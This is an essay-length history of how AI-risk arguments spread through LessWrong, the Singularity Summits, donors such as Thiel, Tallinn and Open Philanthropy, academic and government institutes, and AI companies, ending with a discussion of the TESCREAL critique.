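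Yudkowsky started the discussion site LessWrong in February 2009, with his *Overcoming Bias* posts as its first material. Anyone could read it from anywhere, but in its report for 2009 the institute also called it "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) described how 15 LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and projects for reducing existential risk. The institute was now inviting more people to come at any time of year.

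This probably explains more of the Bay Area's importance than the original move, which brought only three employees. A website that attracted interested readers from many countries, and an institute that invited the keenest of them to one place, could create a hub in a few years. After that, each arrival gave the next person another reason to come. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. The careers organization 80,000 Hours came in 2016 and left for the UK in 2019. In 2018 a LessWrong writer called moving to the Bay "one of the best things a person can do" about existential risk, because of the jobs and the hundreds of like-minded people. Others complained that newcomers arrived expecting a community and found a few well-connected people whom everyone wanted to meet.

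In 2015, the organizations, parties and jobs were in and around Berkeley, so a newcomer could easily have assumed that the ideas had started there too.

### The Singularity Summits

The Summits reached people beyond the mailing lists. The first took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Yudkowsky had forwarded the press release to an Extropian mailing list a month earlier, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches undergraduates and master's students about people and computers, hosted the event. The six co-sponsors were the institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group that two freshmen had founded in 2004. Admission was free. The event listing *Singularity Summit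 at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006) put the seating at around 1,800, and Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) reported that the event was full, with a waiting list. These sources don't show how many people attended.

The speakers did not all agree. Kurzweil gave the keynote and Bostrom came from Oxford. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The environmental writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine through a life-size 3D display. The novelist Cory Doctorow spoke about how fights over copyright could hold technology back. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, used a recent race between driverless cars to discuss how far machines were from human-level skill.

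A few days before the event, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted treaties on intelligent weapons and a public movement like those for consumer safety and the environment, and he suggested James Hughes as a speaker. The absence of such a speaker is consistent with the minus sign that Yudkowsky had put beside regulation in 2001, although the press release doesn't show who chose the speakers. In 2012, however, the institute gave Hibbard a $1,000 prize for a paper on unintended AI behaviour and made him a research associate.

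Later Summits had no Stanford host and moved around.

| Summit | City | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford | Free; about 1,800 seats |
| September 2007 | San Francisco | About 600 people |
| October 2008 | San Jose | One day |
| October 2009 | New York | More than 800 people; $498 a ticket |
| August 2010 | San Francisco | Two days |
| October 2011 | New York | Speakers included Michael Shermer, publisher of *Skeptic* |
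| October 2012 | San Francisco | The last before the sale |

The 2007 figure comes from Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), and the 2009 price from Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). A fundraising appeal, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, names the 2011 speakers and also mentions a smaller Summit in Salt Lake City. On its *Singularity Summit* page, MIRI advertised that the event regularly drew more than 800 people and had about 25 speakers a year, which is small for a technology industry conference but much larger than a mailing list.

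### What Stanford's hosting implied

Emerson wanted people to call the first Summit a Stanford event. When Fight Aging! described the institute as the "principal driving force", he replied that this was only partly accurate, because the Symbolic Systems Program had organized the Summit and the institute was one of the co-sponsors. Yet Emerson was the first media contact on the press release, and he and Thiel moderated the day. Three accounts written after 2006 don't list Stanford's program as a founder. The institute said in its December 2012 newsletter that it had founded the Summit, Singularity University named Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders in a press release that month, and MIRI's page names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel.

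Hosting the event does show that people in one Stanford program thought the subject deserved public discussion and were willing to lend it the university's name and auditorium. That probably mattered a good deal to a six-year-old nonprofit whose chief researcher had never attended college. A journalist or donor who would have ignored an event in a hotel ballroom might well attend one at Stanford.

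But Stanford's hosting of the 2006 Summit does not show that the university endorsed AI risk arguments or that they came out of its research. The hosts called the singularity "a controversial idea". Todd Davies, the program's associate director, said in the press release that some people worked to hasten the event while others thought it unlikely, "or even dangerous and undesirable". The director of Stanford's AI laboratory was scheduled to talk about robot cars.

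### Did the Summits spread worry or optimism?

Kurzweil was prominent at the Summits. He gave the first keynote, served on the institute's board and, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), spoke twice at the 2009 Summit in New York. The institute was drawing on his fame even before the first Summit. In August 2005, Emerson's *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* (2005) offered a signed advance copy of Kurzweil's new book to anyone who donated $200 or more.

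Many outsiders came away with Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, in which people merge with their machines and are far better off. Forbes described the Singularity as the point at which machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence", which is close to Kurzweil's picture and far from Good's. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 assuming he was Kurzweil's disciple. Horgan says in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview "didn't go well" for that reason. If a science journalist about to interview Yudkowsky could make this mistake, people in the audience surely did too.

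Still, every Summit programme for which there is a good record included the risk arguments. The 2006 press release gave a question for each of nine speakers, and by a generous count six of the questions were about control, safety or human survival. Kurzweil's was partly about how people would stay in control. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence could *reduce* other existential risks, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. In 2007 Ronald Bailey reported for *Reason* magazine that the audience was considering whether a superintelligent machine would keep people as pets or turn the whole Earth, including them, into computing material. Omohundro spoke at the same Summit. In 2009 Yudkowsky talked about "Cognitive biases and giant risks". Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, counted more than 30 talks and panels on that year's programme, which also covered macroeconomics and living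 longer. Singularity Institute (2009) had advertised a talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on the mathematics of beauty.

So the Summits did spread the risk arguments, but mainly as one item in a larger and more cheerful package. Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale of the conference, thought that it had always been "off-topic" for the institute and suited Singularity University better. That seems right if the purpose was to convince the audience of the risk. It is less clearly right if the purpose was recruitment. The institute's December 2012 newsletter put the Summit alongside LessWrong as part of 12 years of "movement-building", which had produced a community of supporters and a pool of possible researchers. For that, it would be enough if a few people in each audience of 800 cared more about Yudkowsky's talk than about Kurzweil's. (Twelve years is a stretch, since the institute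 spent the first few of them on design documents and a programming language.)

Singularity University, a training organization that Kurzweil had co-founded in 2008, bought the Summit in December 2012. The conference was best known for Kurzweil's optimism, but the institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a Friendly AI team that would research the danger. It also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. MIRI (2013) announced the new name the following month. The name was easy to spell and pronounce, sounded like those of academic centres such as the Stanford AI Laboratory, and reflected "shifting priorities toward more technical research". Singularity University did not keep up the Summit's tradition for long.

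### Chalmers and DeepMind

People often credit the Summits with two larger effects. The first is that David Chalmers, a prominent philosopher of mind, wrote his 2010 paper on the singularity because he was invited to the 2009 Summit. He was a headline speaker there, in New York that October, and philosophers often turn invited talks into papers, so the Summit probably did at least prompt this one. That would be an important success, because the paper set out the case for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises for academic philosophers, many of whom had never read Good. But the Summit would have amplified an argument that had already been in print for half a century, and the invitation explains the timing of Chalmers's paper much better than its conclusions.

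The other story is about DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. People usually say that the founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the 2010 Summit to get an introduction to Thiel, who became an early investor. This is plausible, since Thiel had backed the Summits from the start, but it depends on a private conversation, so it's harder to confirm from dated records than Chalmers's appearance.

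Legg seems to have been arguing with Yudkowsky online two years before the Summit, so he, at least, did not need it to find the institute's circle. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* objected in 2008 that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first probably wouldn't be the first to build one. The commenter also doubted that anybody could solve it without a concrete design to work on. A reply addresses him as Shane, and the copy on LessWrong adds the surname Legg.

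If the story about Thiel is true, the Summit's largest practical effect may have been to help fund DeepMind, a company that set out to build the kind of machine Yudkowsky was warning about. Legg also took the danger seriously, but Thiel's investment is not evidence that the Summit persuaded him or anyone else that the risk arguments were correct.

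## Who paid for the arguments to spread, and which institutions took them up?

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky in July 2000, were also its first important donors. They funded his $24,000-a-year research fellowship and let him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 personal money troubles forced them to stop. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that an earlier donor had covered four more months, and that he needed about $32,000 a year to live as he had before. If nobody came forward, he would spend his savings and then look for a job.

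He expected little from the large foundations. They took months to decide, he wrote, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He hoped for a small foundation whose one or two founders could make up their own minds quickly. Most of the later big donors fit that description, which suggests one reason so many of them had made their money in technology. Someone with a new fortune could give to a strange cause without asking a committee. These donors may also have liked ideas about technology.

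The Atkinses' money cannot explain the intelligence explosion argument, because Good had published it, with its full premises, by 1965, some 35 years before they gave anything. Their money probably did support the writing of *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2001, two months after the institute began accepting donations. That work contains the early example of an AI that turns the solar system into computers. One piece of instrumental convergence therefore probably depended on donors, though the donors were a couple who had helped found the institute in Georgia, years before it moved to California.

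For the next three years the Singularity Institute relied on small gifts. In its May 2004 bulletin, it thanked Edwin Evans for $7,000, Mikko Rauhala for $1,200, and a handful of people for sums between $10 and $200. It was seeking $10,000 in matching funds to pay Yudkowsky what it called a "subsistence salary". A drive from July to October raised $35,000, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of an encyclopedia article about the institute. The article describes the main donors as transhumanists and futurists who thought rogue AI a greater threat than weapons of mass destruction. If so, they gave because they already believed the argument.

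### Thiel's matching gifts

On 20 December 2005 Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal, began matching donations to the institute up to $100,000. The drive had reached that limit when it closed on 19 February 2006, so it raised about $200,000, nearly six times as much as the 2004 drive. Timelines treats this as the start of a period, lasting until 2015, in which Thiel and later his foundation were important funders of the institute.

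Of the three main arguments, only Omohundro's general case for instrumental convergence appeared after Thiel began giving money. Omohundro wrote it at his own company and probably first presented it at the September 2007 Summit. Thiel hosted the Summit's launch party at his San Francisco townhouse, where the interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* remembered perhaps 100 "digerati". Thiel may well have helped Omohundro find an audience, but there is no sign that he funded the work behind the argument.

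Thiel also backed a much larger drive in 2007, with $400,000 in matching funds. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described its purpose as long-term research on safe, stable AI that could improve itself. The announcement quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* also mentioned education and outreach. It thanked several matching donors, which is consistent with the statement in Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* that Thiel provided half of the matching money.

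The Singularity Institute was one of Thiel's many unusual causes. In 2010 he invited wealthy people to hear from it and seven other groups, including one that wanted to build cities at sea and another that worked on extending human life. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports that his foundation would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per group. The reporter counted roughly 200 people, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching money from the evening.

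Other donors were arriving by then. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, joined Edwin Evans in matching gifts up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. Tallinn said he followed a group ten time zones away because he had found none on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. Singularity Institute's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, and the technology company Quixey among the backers of the next drive.

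### MIRI's own figures

The table below uses the running donor totals in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, as updated on 30 April 2026. The last column gives an early gift with a known date, which may not be the donor's first.

| Donor | Total | Background | Early dated gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Gives away mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz | August 2016 |
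| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | 2017 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Grant-maker that draws heavily on Tallinn's money | May 2020 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Developer of Skype and Kazaa | Winter 2010–11 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | PayPal co-founder's foundation | Winter 2005–06 (Thiel himself) |
| Edwin Evans | $639,196 | Co-founder of Linc Global | Spring 2004 |

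MIRI says that its totals for recent donors include matching funds, so part of a total may be somebody else's money. It does not repeat that note above its list of past donors, which includes the Thiel Foundation. MIRI also names only people who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognized. The Atkinses are not listed, and the free housing they gave Yudkowsky would be hard to include in any total.

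The list also leaves out MIRI's largest donor, an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists this investor first among donors of $500,000 or more. The 2021 gift alone was worth $15,592,829. A different anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026, is listed between Buterin and Tallinn. If MIRI ordered the donors by size, that person gave between $1.6 million and $5.4 million.

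The early donors also mattered more than their totals suggest. Thiel's first $100,000 went to an organization that had recently been trying to cover a single modest salary. Open Philanthropy has given nearly ten times as much as Thiel's foundation, but its first grant went to an organization that already had staff, a research programme and an international following.

Some of the money came from people who were not rich. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors, some of whom also helped to publicize the arguments. Scott Siskind, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave $45,500, and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, gave $33,230. According to Timelines, several of the larger donors first came across MIRI through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction he began publishing in 2010.

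### What the institute did with it

At first, most of the institute's money went to Yudkowsky's living expenses. It later paid for an executive director, a summer intern programme and the visiting fellows. For a while the institute also spent money on trying to build general AI, and in 2008 it made a grant that helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project with that aim. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, ran its side of the work, and a Google programme funded 11 interns. The institute lost interest after Emerson left, and Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010. Some of the money for making AI safe therefore went to building AI, which suggests that the donors were not funding a consistent message.

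The Summits cost money to stage, but they also helped raise it. In a notice reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), organizers told ticket buyers that the price counted as a donation and that almost all of it would support research. In 2011, the institute asked donors to help fund the Summit as well as research. LessWrong supplied recruits and probably brought in some donors.

After selling the Summit, MIRI concentrated on mathematics. It had begun a series of week-long workshops on logic and probability in November 2012. The workshops could also lead to jobs. Soares attended the sixth in December 2013, while he worked at Google. MIRI announced his hiring in March 2014, and he was its director by June 2015. In 2018 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization, ran eight workshops to introduce computer scientists to AI risk. Anyone convinced at one of these could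 look for a salaried job working on the problem, whereas in 2002 Yudkowsky had struggled to fund one such job.

### How a sceptical funder came round

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell. A GiveWell staff member wrote in *Singularity Summit* in June 2010 that all he knew of the subject came from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and conversations with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. This funder had therefore heard the case only from the institute and its friends.

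Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, discussed MIRI with its staff in February 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn about it that summer. In May 2012 he published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in August 2016, but still described "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

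Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI larger grants of $3.75 million in 2017, about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. It made the 2017 grant partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed a MIRI paper very positively, and partly because it was now giving more widely in the field, so supporting MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Three months before that grant, Open Philanthropy's programme officer Daniel Dewey had published his reasons for finding other lines of research more promising. According to the EA Forum, the total had passed $14.7 million by July 2022. Going by MIRI's current figure, it has received at most about $1.2 million since then.

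This history partly supports Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement was built from the top. From 2016, a few very large donors could decide which organizations grew. People also moved between Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded. Muehlhauser, for example, stepped down as MIRI's director in 2015 to work at Open Philanthropy. But the claim describes the first 15 years poorly. MIRI then survived on support from people who had read its work online, and its most important future funder was publicly declining to recommend it.

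### Oxford, Cambridge and Boston

The first university institute to take up the arguments was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Its initial support came from James Martin, a British technology author who had endowed a school at the university to study the century's large problems.

| Institution | Founded | Place | Early funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | James Martin |
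| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge, England | Jaan Tallinn |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Tallinn, then Elon Musk |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Berkeley | Open Philanthropy |

Only one of these four is in California, and it came last. Their funders overlap more than their locations do. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn co-founded the second and third organizations and gave to the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Musk, who had been influenced by Bostrom's views, also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute. So academic institutions on two continents had taken up the arguments by 2014, but Tallinn was often one of the people paying for the work.

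According to Timelines, the Singularity Summits also played a key part in getting the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, interested. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Soares later called it the turning point at which leading academics began to pay attention. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year for a worldwide research programme.

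Academic interest did not always depend on donors. In December 2009, the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. It probably exposed more computer science students to the idea than all the Summits combined. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, founded the Berkeley centre in 2016.

Donors who worried about AI were also a small part of AI philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted the large gifts that nine wealthy people had announced since 2015. Most of the money was for developing AI or teaching it, including $350 million for a new college at MIT. Musk's $10 million was less than 2 percent of the total. The count omits some important grants, such as Open Philanthropy's to MIRI in 2017 and its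 $30 million to OpenAI the same year. Even if we add both and treat them entirely as spending on risk, risk still accounts for under a tenth of the total.

Money could not guarantee the Oxford institute a permanent home either. Rich supporters had helped it grow, but Oxford controlled its place in the university. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about it, reports that the closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy.

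### What was written on donors' money

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best example of work that depended on the new institutions. He wrote it while running the Future of Humanity Institute, and Timelines says that MIRI contributed substantially to its publication. By funding those two organizations, Martin, Thiel, Tallinn and others helped make the book possible, even if none of them paid for work on it directly.

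The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence take up one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Both were in print by 2008, and Bostrom used his paperclip example two years before founding his institute. Much of the rest of the book was newer, including its discussion of how quickly an intelligence explosion might unfold, whether the leading project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, and how to give a machine good values. Paid research time very likely helped Bostrom develop this newer material, because a philosopher with a full teaching load would have found it hard to write the same book.

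A critic can therefore fairly say that wealthy donors helped to produce the most influential book about AI risk, but it doesn't follow that they produced its central arguments. The 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* is an intermediate case, because Bostrom wrote it at the institute but was refining a claim he had already published. The donors may have paid for the claim's name and careful wording.

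### Into the companies

The founders of the AI companies learned of the arguments through some of the same people who funded them. Hagey (2025), in an extract from a biography of Sam Altman, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel, which supports the story about the 2010 Summit. Hagey also traces the idea for OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. Tallinn and Musk were early backers of OpenAI, which began in San Francisco in December 2015. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

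The blog post *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (2025), which summarizes the same extract, adds that OpenAI researchers read LessWrong and that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had run a reading group on it at his previous employer, the payments company Stripe. This account is second-hand, but it describes a plausible way for an argument to enter a company without a grant.

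Dario Amodei was in contact with the institute's funders before his written debate of 2013. In 2011, ten years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was on the first phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He was then paying for research on the dangers of advanced AI and also investing in a company that built it. Such an investment gives a funder of risk research a financial interest in the industry's success, though Tallinn could reasonably think that a careful company was better than a careless one, as the Singularity Institute's representative had argued about Friendly AI in 2006.

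### Into government

Governments set up their own institutes much later, with public money. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it held an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced a similar body within its National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had debated the risk with Yudkowsky in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, so at least one person moved from the forums to a government post in under three years.

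This was full institutionalization, with salaries, budgets and official duties, but it is weaker evidence that governments accepted the three arguments. An official may want to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network without having an opinion on the intelligence explosion. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

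### Who pays now?

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, although MIRI still used the old name on its donor list the following April. Technology fortunes remain the main source of money, but MIRI's largest sums have come from cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave MIRI digital currency in 2021 and allowed it to spend no more than $2.5 million a year until 2024. As far as the announcement shows, the donor set no conditions on the content of the research.

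Staff of the AI companies may soon matter more than any of these donors. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Pledged money has not yet been given, and they may direct much of it to global health or other causes. MIRI's list already includes modest gifts from people with such careers. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave $10,055, though the list does not show when.

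If even a small part of the pledged money goes to AI risk groups, those groups will depend partly on people whose wealth rises with the value of an AI company. That could affect which work gets done and which criticisms get heard. The money can't have influenced where the arguments began, because the most recent one was published 13 years before Anthropic was founded.

### Thiel turns against the people he funded

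Thiel has described his disappointment with the institute several times. At a conference in November 2021, he recalled talking to people in its circle and realizing that they no longer wanted the technology to happen. He said they wanted to slow down and talked only about existential risks. In January 2023 he told the Oxford Union, a debating society, that the institute had once promoted an "accelerationist utopian technology", with a little caution. By 2015, he said, it seemed to have become an "escapist Burning Man camp" and moved from transhumanism to something "Luddite". *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. As confirmation, Thiel read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with more dignity.

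Thiel's language became harsher. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on *Conversations with Tyler*, he compared effective altruists and the rationalists of the East Bay to Calvinists. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, and the *Washington Post* obtained recordings. Fortune (2026) reports that he described a modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) adds that he called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* notes that he had once funded Yudkowsky.

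Thiel's memory of the early institute is only partly accurate. Yudkowsky had written about the danger in the strongest terms in 2001, more than four years before Thiel's first gift, and the 2007 drive that Thiel backed was for research on safe systems. But Thiel was right that the institute's outlook had changed. Two decades after it set out to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky, its founder, held much the same premises about goals and resources, but he had become far more pessimistic and thought nobody would solve the problem in time.

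Thiel also seems to accept some of the reasoning. At the 2021 conference, according to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, he said that human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so the odds of a programmer finding a friendly one were "massively against us". This argument is close to the orthogonality thesis. He has at times been less worried than Musk because he thought such machines were far away. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his undated answer to a student's question, in which he compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing on Earth and treated it as more a political question than an economic one. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about the remedy, because he fears that a government strong enough to stop AI would be a tyranny.

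Thiel's break with the institute suggests that donors have limited control over what an organization says. He gave money for a decade, sat on the institute's advisory board and hosted its guests at his house, but it still moved towards a position that he despises. His support ended in 2015, the year he says he noticed the change. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the institute in August 2016, so the institute did not have to win him back.

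This is one case, and Thiel may have been an unusually relaxed donor. An organization with only one possible funder would have had stronger reasons to keep that funder happy. Thiel also had influence that didn't depend on any say over the institute's publications, because his money helped keep it going when few other rich people had heard of it. By 2023 he apparently thought the institute's ideas had become too influential. In the account based on Hagey's extract, he warned Altman that Yudkowsky had won over about half of the people at OpenAI.

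## Which stages do the cultural-origin critiques concern?

Thiel has offered Yudkowsky as an example of a modern Antichrist, but Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres put the two men in the same movement. Gebru studies bias in algorithms and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who spent years among people working to prevent human extinction and then turned against their ideas. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers seven ideologies:

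- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism:** the first organized form of transhumanism, which emerged in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism:** transhumanism with an emphasis on the Singularity, usually meaning an intelligence explosion.
- **Cosmism:** humanity should colonize space and eventually re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason and decide better.
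- **Effective altruism:** a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, using evidence.
- **Longtermism:** the value of what people do now depends mainly on its effects in the far future.

The acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand for a list of movements. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres recalls that their draft had become unmanageable because they had to repeat such a list for one person after another. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, worked with the leading Cosmist, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. The finished paper appeared in April 2024 in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. It makes claims about ancestry,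 membership, money and the effects of trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and checking each would require different records.

### Descent from eugenics

The DAIR paper divides eugenics into two waves. Followers of Francis Galton tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, which would take many generations. From the 1990s, others hoped to use genetic engineering and similar technologies to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres say that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other six ideologies are closely connected to it, so the whole bundle has "a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". They also argue that some of the old attitudes survive. Their evidence includes the community's preoccupation with IQ and its leading figures' support for Charles Murray, whose work on intelligence they regard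 as scientific racism.

Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected the link to be roundabout and was surprised to find it direct. Her example was Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name in a 2007 book and wrote a Cosmist manifesto. She says he wanted AGI so that he could create beings that were no longer human. This is decent evidence about Goertzel's reasons for building AGI, and he is not a marginal figure, since he later directed research at the Singularity Institute. But it concerns why people want to build AGI. DAIR likewise describes the paper's target as the values behind the goal of AGI.

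Gebru and Torres make a claim about ancestry, which comes before any of the six stages. If they are right, values older than the AI risk arguments led some people to want a superintelligence. We would still learn little from this about Good, who warned of human extermination in a 1958 lecture. The evidence about Goertzel and Bostrom comes from decades later, so a historian would need to connect Good himself with eugenics to extend the claim to him.

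Other writers have since applied the claim to people who fear AGI as well as people who want it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness in AI safety, cites Gebru and Torres for the view that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in second-wave eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a broader version, in which all concerns about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) are rooted in eugenics. It adds that some researchers in AI ethics think this ideology undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research.

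This is partly excusable, because the people trying to build AGI have often been the same people who worried about it, as Yudkowsky was in 2001. But Goertzel's reasons for wanting AGI do not explain why someone else fears it, and a claim about "intellectual legitimacy" needs further argument beyond a history of who influenced whom.

Matthew Adelstein replied in *Against TESCREALISM*, a post on his blog, Bentham's Bulldog. He mocks the idea that "coming out of" eugenics passes from one movement to the next like a virus, as if a man would be a eugenicist because his great-great-grandfather was one. He says that the political philosopher John Rawls also supported eugenics, and that nobody thinks this discredits everything Rawls wrote.

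Adelstein then offers a better pedigree. Effective altruism, he says, traces its roots to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and more broadly to Peter Singer, none of whom is a eugenicist. This is a mistake in tactics. Torres cites Singer as evidence for the other side, because of a 1980s book that, according to Torres, endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies. Once Adelstein defends the movement by its ancestors, he has to defend the ancestors too. His example about Rawls was enough without them. (When an argument's history can count against it is a separate question, and the answer is not always "never".)

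### Shared members or a shared creed?

Gebru says she uses one acronym because the people "all go to the same conferences" and belong to each other's movements. This is a claim about incubation, and there is good evidence for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for instance, were both on the Extropians list. If a small circle discussed these ideas mostly among themselves, agreement among ten members is much weaker evidence for an argument than agreement among ten strangers.

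Torres goes further and calls the bundle a cohesive entity. Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan argues that an outsider can see what Yudkowsky shares with the investor Marc Andreessen, just as a medieval peasant who heard about American politics would notice how much Republicans and Democrats had in common, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the most important technologies, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars.

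An AI risk argument requires something like the claim that human minds aren't unique. If people had an ability that no machine could ever have, no machine could surpass them at everything. The argument doesn't require people to want to expand into space, because a program with the goal of computing more digits of pi would be just as dangerous to people who were happy to stay on Earth.

Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared background assumptions as a creed, as though anyone who believes one part believes the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist or an Extropian. But the DAIR paper says that the ideologies drive the race for AGI "even though not everyone associated" with that goal holds them, and Torres has since said that an effective altruist who cares only about poverty or animal welfare is not a TESCREAList.

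A worse problem with the label "TESCREAList" is that you can't tell from it whether someone accepts any of the AI risk arguments. Torres divides the movement into accelerationists, who think AGI will probably go well, and doomers, who think it will probably kill everyone. Torres places both in one school because they hope for the same future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality. That may be a sensible way to classify people by their hopes, but the two groups disagree about how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, which is what AI risk arguments are about.

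### The same donors, blamed for opposite things

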